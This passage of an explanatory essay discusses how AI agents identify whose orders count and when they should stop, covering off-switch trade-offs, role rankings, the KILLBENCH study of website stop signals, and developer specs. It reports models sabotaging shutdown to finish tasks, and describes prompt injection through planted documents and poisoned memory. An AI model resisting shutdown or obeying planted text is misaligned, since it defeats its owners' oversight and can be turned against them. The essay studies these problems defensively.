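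The rule lets anyone halt the machine, so if an impostor who always presses the button is there too often, it is no longer worthwhile for the robot to ask about the papers. Whether the rule is still worth having depends on how needless stops compare with emergencies in frequency and harm. Suppose a needless stop loses Ruth a day's work, worth 1, and a failure to stop in an emergency loses her 50. If the robot checks identity before stopping and wrongly rejects her 5 per cent of the time, each emergency loses her 2.5 on average. The open switch is better as long as there are fewer than 2.5 needless stops for every emergency.

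A button on the back of a household robot probably meets that condition, since few strangers get near it, but an agent that takes messages from the whole internet probably doesn't. The rule also works poorly for any machine meant to protect something. If Ruth's robot guards the house, Colin will start by pressing the button, and an attacker on a computer network would start by switching off the program that defends it.

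Open switches also bring back the detour problem, even for robots with no faults. If strangers press the button in one round out of ten, and the robot expects a payoff of 2 from finishing its job, it gains from any detour around the switch that takes less than 0.2 off that payoff. Ruth would gain from that detour too, unless she needed to press the button herself. A designer who wants an open switch therefore needs something like Nayebi's second term, which ranks a working switch above the task.

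Two additions reduce the rule's drawbacks. The robot can report every stop to Ruth's phone, and only she should be able to restart it. A designer can also shorten the list of people who may stop the machine. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, gives the power to shut an agent down to its owner, who keeps it running, and the right to direct it to the person it acts for. These can be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. Letting a vendor stop Ruth's robot but not command it gives one more party the power to stop it without extending that power to passersby.

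### Ranked roles in language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually identify their principal by rule instead of inferring who it is. Software marks each message with a role, and training teaches the model which roles have priority. The company that trained the model comes first, followed by the operator and then the user. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. Text from outside, such as web pages, emails and tool outputs, has no authority of its own.

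OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root covers rules that no message in a conversation can override, and "developer" is OpenAI's word for the operator. If Colin emails Ruth's agent and tells it to send him the door code, his instruction has no authority because it came in an email, so the agent doesn't need to work out what he is like or what Ruth thinks of him.

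In practice, this ranking can fail, because the model reads all the roles as one stream of text and has only a learned tendency to follow the role marks. An attacker can plant instructions in a page or document, and the agent may treat them as its user's. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", in which outside text gains the standing of the principal. A planted document can also alter an agent's long-term memory and change what it does weeks later in an unrelated session.

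OpenAI has also deliberately blurred the boundary. Since October 2025, it has allowed its models to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This allows an agent to follow the instructions in a file when a user asks it to. But the agent still has to judge what the user intended, and if it judges wrongly, it may follow a planted instruction.

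Models do not reliably obey even the instructions at the top of the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which language models learned partway through a series of tasks that they were about to be shut down. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although the system prompt should carry more weight. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the system prompt the same strict priority over users that they give to a shutdown command. This would enforce the ranking, but an impostor who could write the system prompt would then have that priority too.

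### Halting someone else's agent

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) reverses the roles, so that the person in charge of the agent is malicious and an outsider tries to stop the agent. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests whether text on a website can halt an agent that is carrying out a harmful task there. It covers eight kinds of harm, 550 harmful requests and four agent setups. The agent always meets the text on the second page it visits, so the results measure whether agents comply with a stop signal they have read.

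Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text and counted how often the agent stopped as soon as it met one, excluding agents that had already refused on their own. The two strongest texts averaged 47 and 46 per cent, a plain legal notice 23 per cent, and the weakest 4 per cent. The best single result was 98 per cent. Averaged over the four texts, GPT-5.2 stopped 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 only 9 per cent.

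Role ranking works against the outsider here, which is the website. With Grok 4.3, the website text with the highest average across all the tests halted 71 per cent of harmful runs in the default set-up and 31 per cent when a system prompt told the agent to ignore such signals. The attacker wrote that system prompt, and the ranking put his instructions above the website's, as it is designed to.

The texts also halted agents that were doing nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 250 legitimate tasks with each text in place:

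| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Text that an algorithm selected for its effect on several models | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Optimized string of characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Lee and colleagues write that such a signal "stops whatever agent reads it". Suppose one visiting agent in a hundred is malicious and a site uses the text in the fourth row. In every hundred visits, the text would stop an average of 0.5 malicious runs and spoil about 56 legitimate tasks. They suggest placing signals only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages. They ran each test once and tried the legitimate tasks on only one model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the losses are far too large to be noise.

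This applies the stop-for-anyone rule in the setting that suits it least. Anybody who can edit a page that Ruth's agent reads may be able to halt it, including a shop that doesn't want her to compare prices. Yet outsiders still don't have a dependable way to stop an agent that Colin has stolen, particularly if he has told it what to ignore. A button that cuts the agent's access to its tools, and doesn't rely on the text the agent reads, would be closer to Carey's small verified module.

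### What the developers ask of a model whose chain of command has failed

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes being open to correction from being obedient. Under it, Claude owes no one blind obedience, least of all whoever is talking to it or has gained control of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorization, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

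Anthropic's rule is nearly the same as stopping for anyone and acting only for the rightful principal. Its requirement not to resist matters most when the model is mistaken. Evidence of a theft can be forged, like the false warning that a researcher emailed to two agents in *Agents of Chaos*. If a model believed such a message and were free to fight back, the forger would have turned it against its owner. Under Anthropic's rule, the forger can at most make the model stop working.

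The drawback is that the model does not resist a real thief either. He can shut it down, which does little harm, but he can also retrain it until it no longer detects that it was stolen. The rule makes the model useless to him at first, but further protection depends on whoever secures the weights.

OpenAI relies more on the ranking itself. Its current Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

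Developers and users are positions, like H. Someone with a stolen developer account gives orders as the developer, and the ranking offers no way to tell him from the real one. Rules at the Root level, which rank above the developer, still bind him, so the theft gives him only the powers that OpenAI was willing to give any customer. This limit protects the public better than it protects Ruth, because a customer may well want some of the things Colin orders, such as throwing out old papers, and few of his orders would break a rule written for everyone.

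Both documents describe what the companies aim for. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully match it. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests to measure the gap (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

### A mandate is not a preference

Dias Ferreira calls the authority to act for someone a mandate. It states what the agent may do on a person's behalf, and that person can revoke it. Unlike a preference, a mandate cannot be inferred from orders alone. Twenty orders for tea can convince a robot that its principal likes tea, but no number of orders can make Colin the principal. Mandates also distinguish cases that look the same to a robot that learns only from behaviour. The mandate passes to Dana when Ruth sells her the robot, but it stays with Ruth when Colin steals the robot or when Ruth switches from coffee to tea.

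Once the mandate fixes whose wishes count, the robot can learn from that person alone, which preference inference does well. A record of who held the mandate on each day would also let it discard what it learned during a theft. Without the mandate, serving the wrong person more faithfully only makes matters worse. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to keep their principal's secrets from the other side and to disregard manipulative information, which reduced leaks in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points. They state that they assume a legitimate principal. If Colin takes the principal's place, the same training teaches the agent to keep his secrets from Ruth and to discount her protests as manipulation.

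Critics reply that fixed rules are rigid. Suppose Ruth collapses, and a neighbour asks the robot through the letterbox to open the door for the paramedics. A robot that strictly follows its rule refuses, because the neighbour has no mandate. A robot that learns Ruth's preferences would open the door, because she would want it to. Ruth could have written an exception for emergencies, but Colin would then have learned to claim falsely that there was one.

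In practice, developers' rules are not so strict. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes the chain of command as "deontological", meaning that it follows duties and rules instead of weighing outcomes. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain also covers incomplete instructions, where the model has to fill in the details. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* asks that all other training and instructions agree with both its letter and its spirit. To find the spirit of a rule, a model has to infer what its writers wanted, so a forger who can't change the rule can still try to influence how the model interprets it. Examples could limit this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases.

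The other objection is that credentials can be stolen. A robot that obeys whoever holds Ruth's password will obey Colin on every subject as soon as he has it, whereas a robot that had learned her taste in drinks resisted his orders for twenty mornings. But Ruth can regain control the same day by cancelling the password, while the preference learner may need weeks of orders to change back. A stolen credential therefore does most harm when nobody notices the theft.

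The two approaches can be combined here. Learned preferences shouldn't give anyone authority, but they can show that something is wrong. In the earlier example with an identity variable, four unexpected orders for tea raised the probability of a new person to 77 per cent. A robot with a mandate rule can respond by asking for a second proof of identity through a channel that a password thief is unlikely to control, such as a call to Ruth's phone. It needn't decide from the orders who its principal is. Until the proof arrives, it can decline new orders and leave its off switch alone. This check won't detect a password thief who orders the usual coffee, so orders that could do serious damage should always need the second proof.
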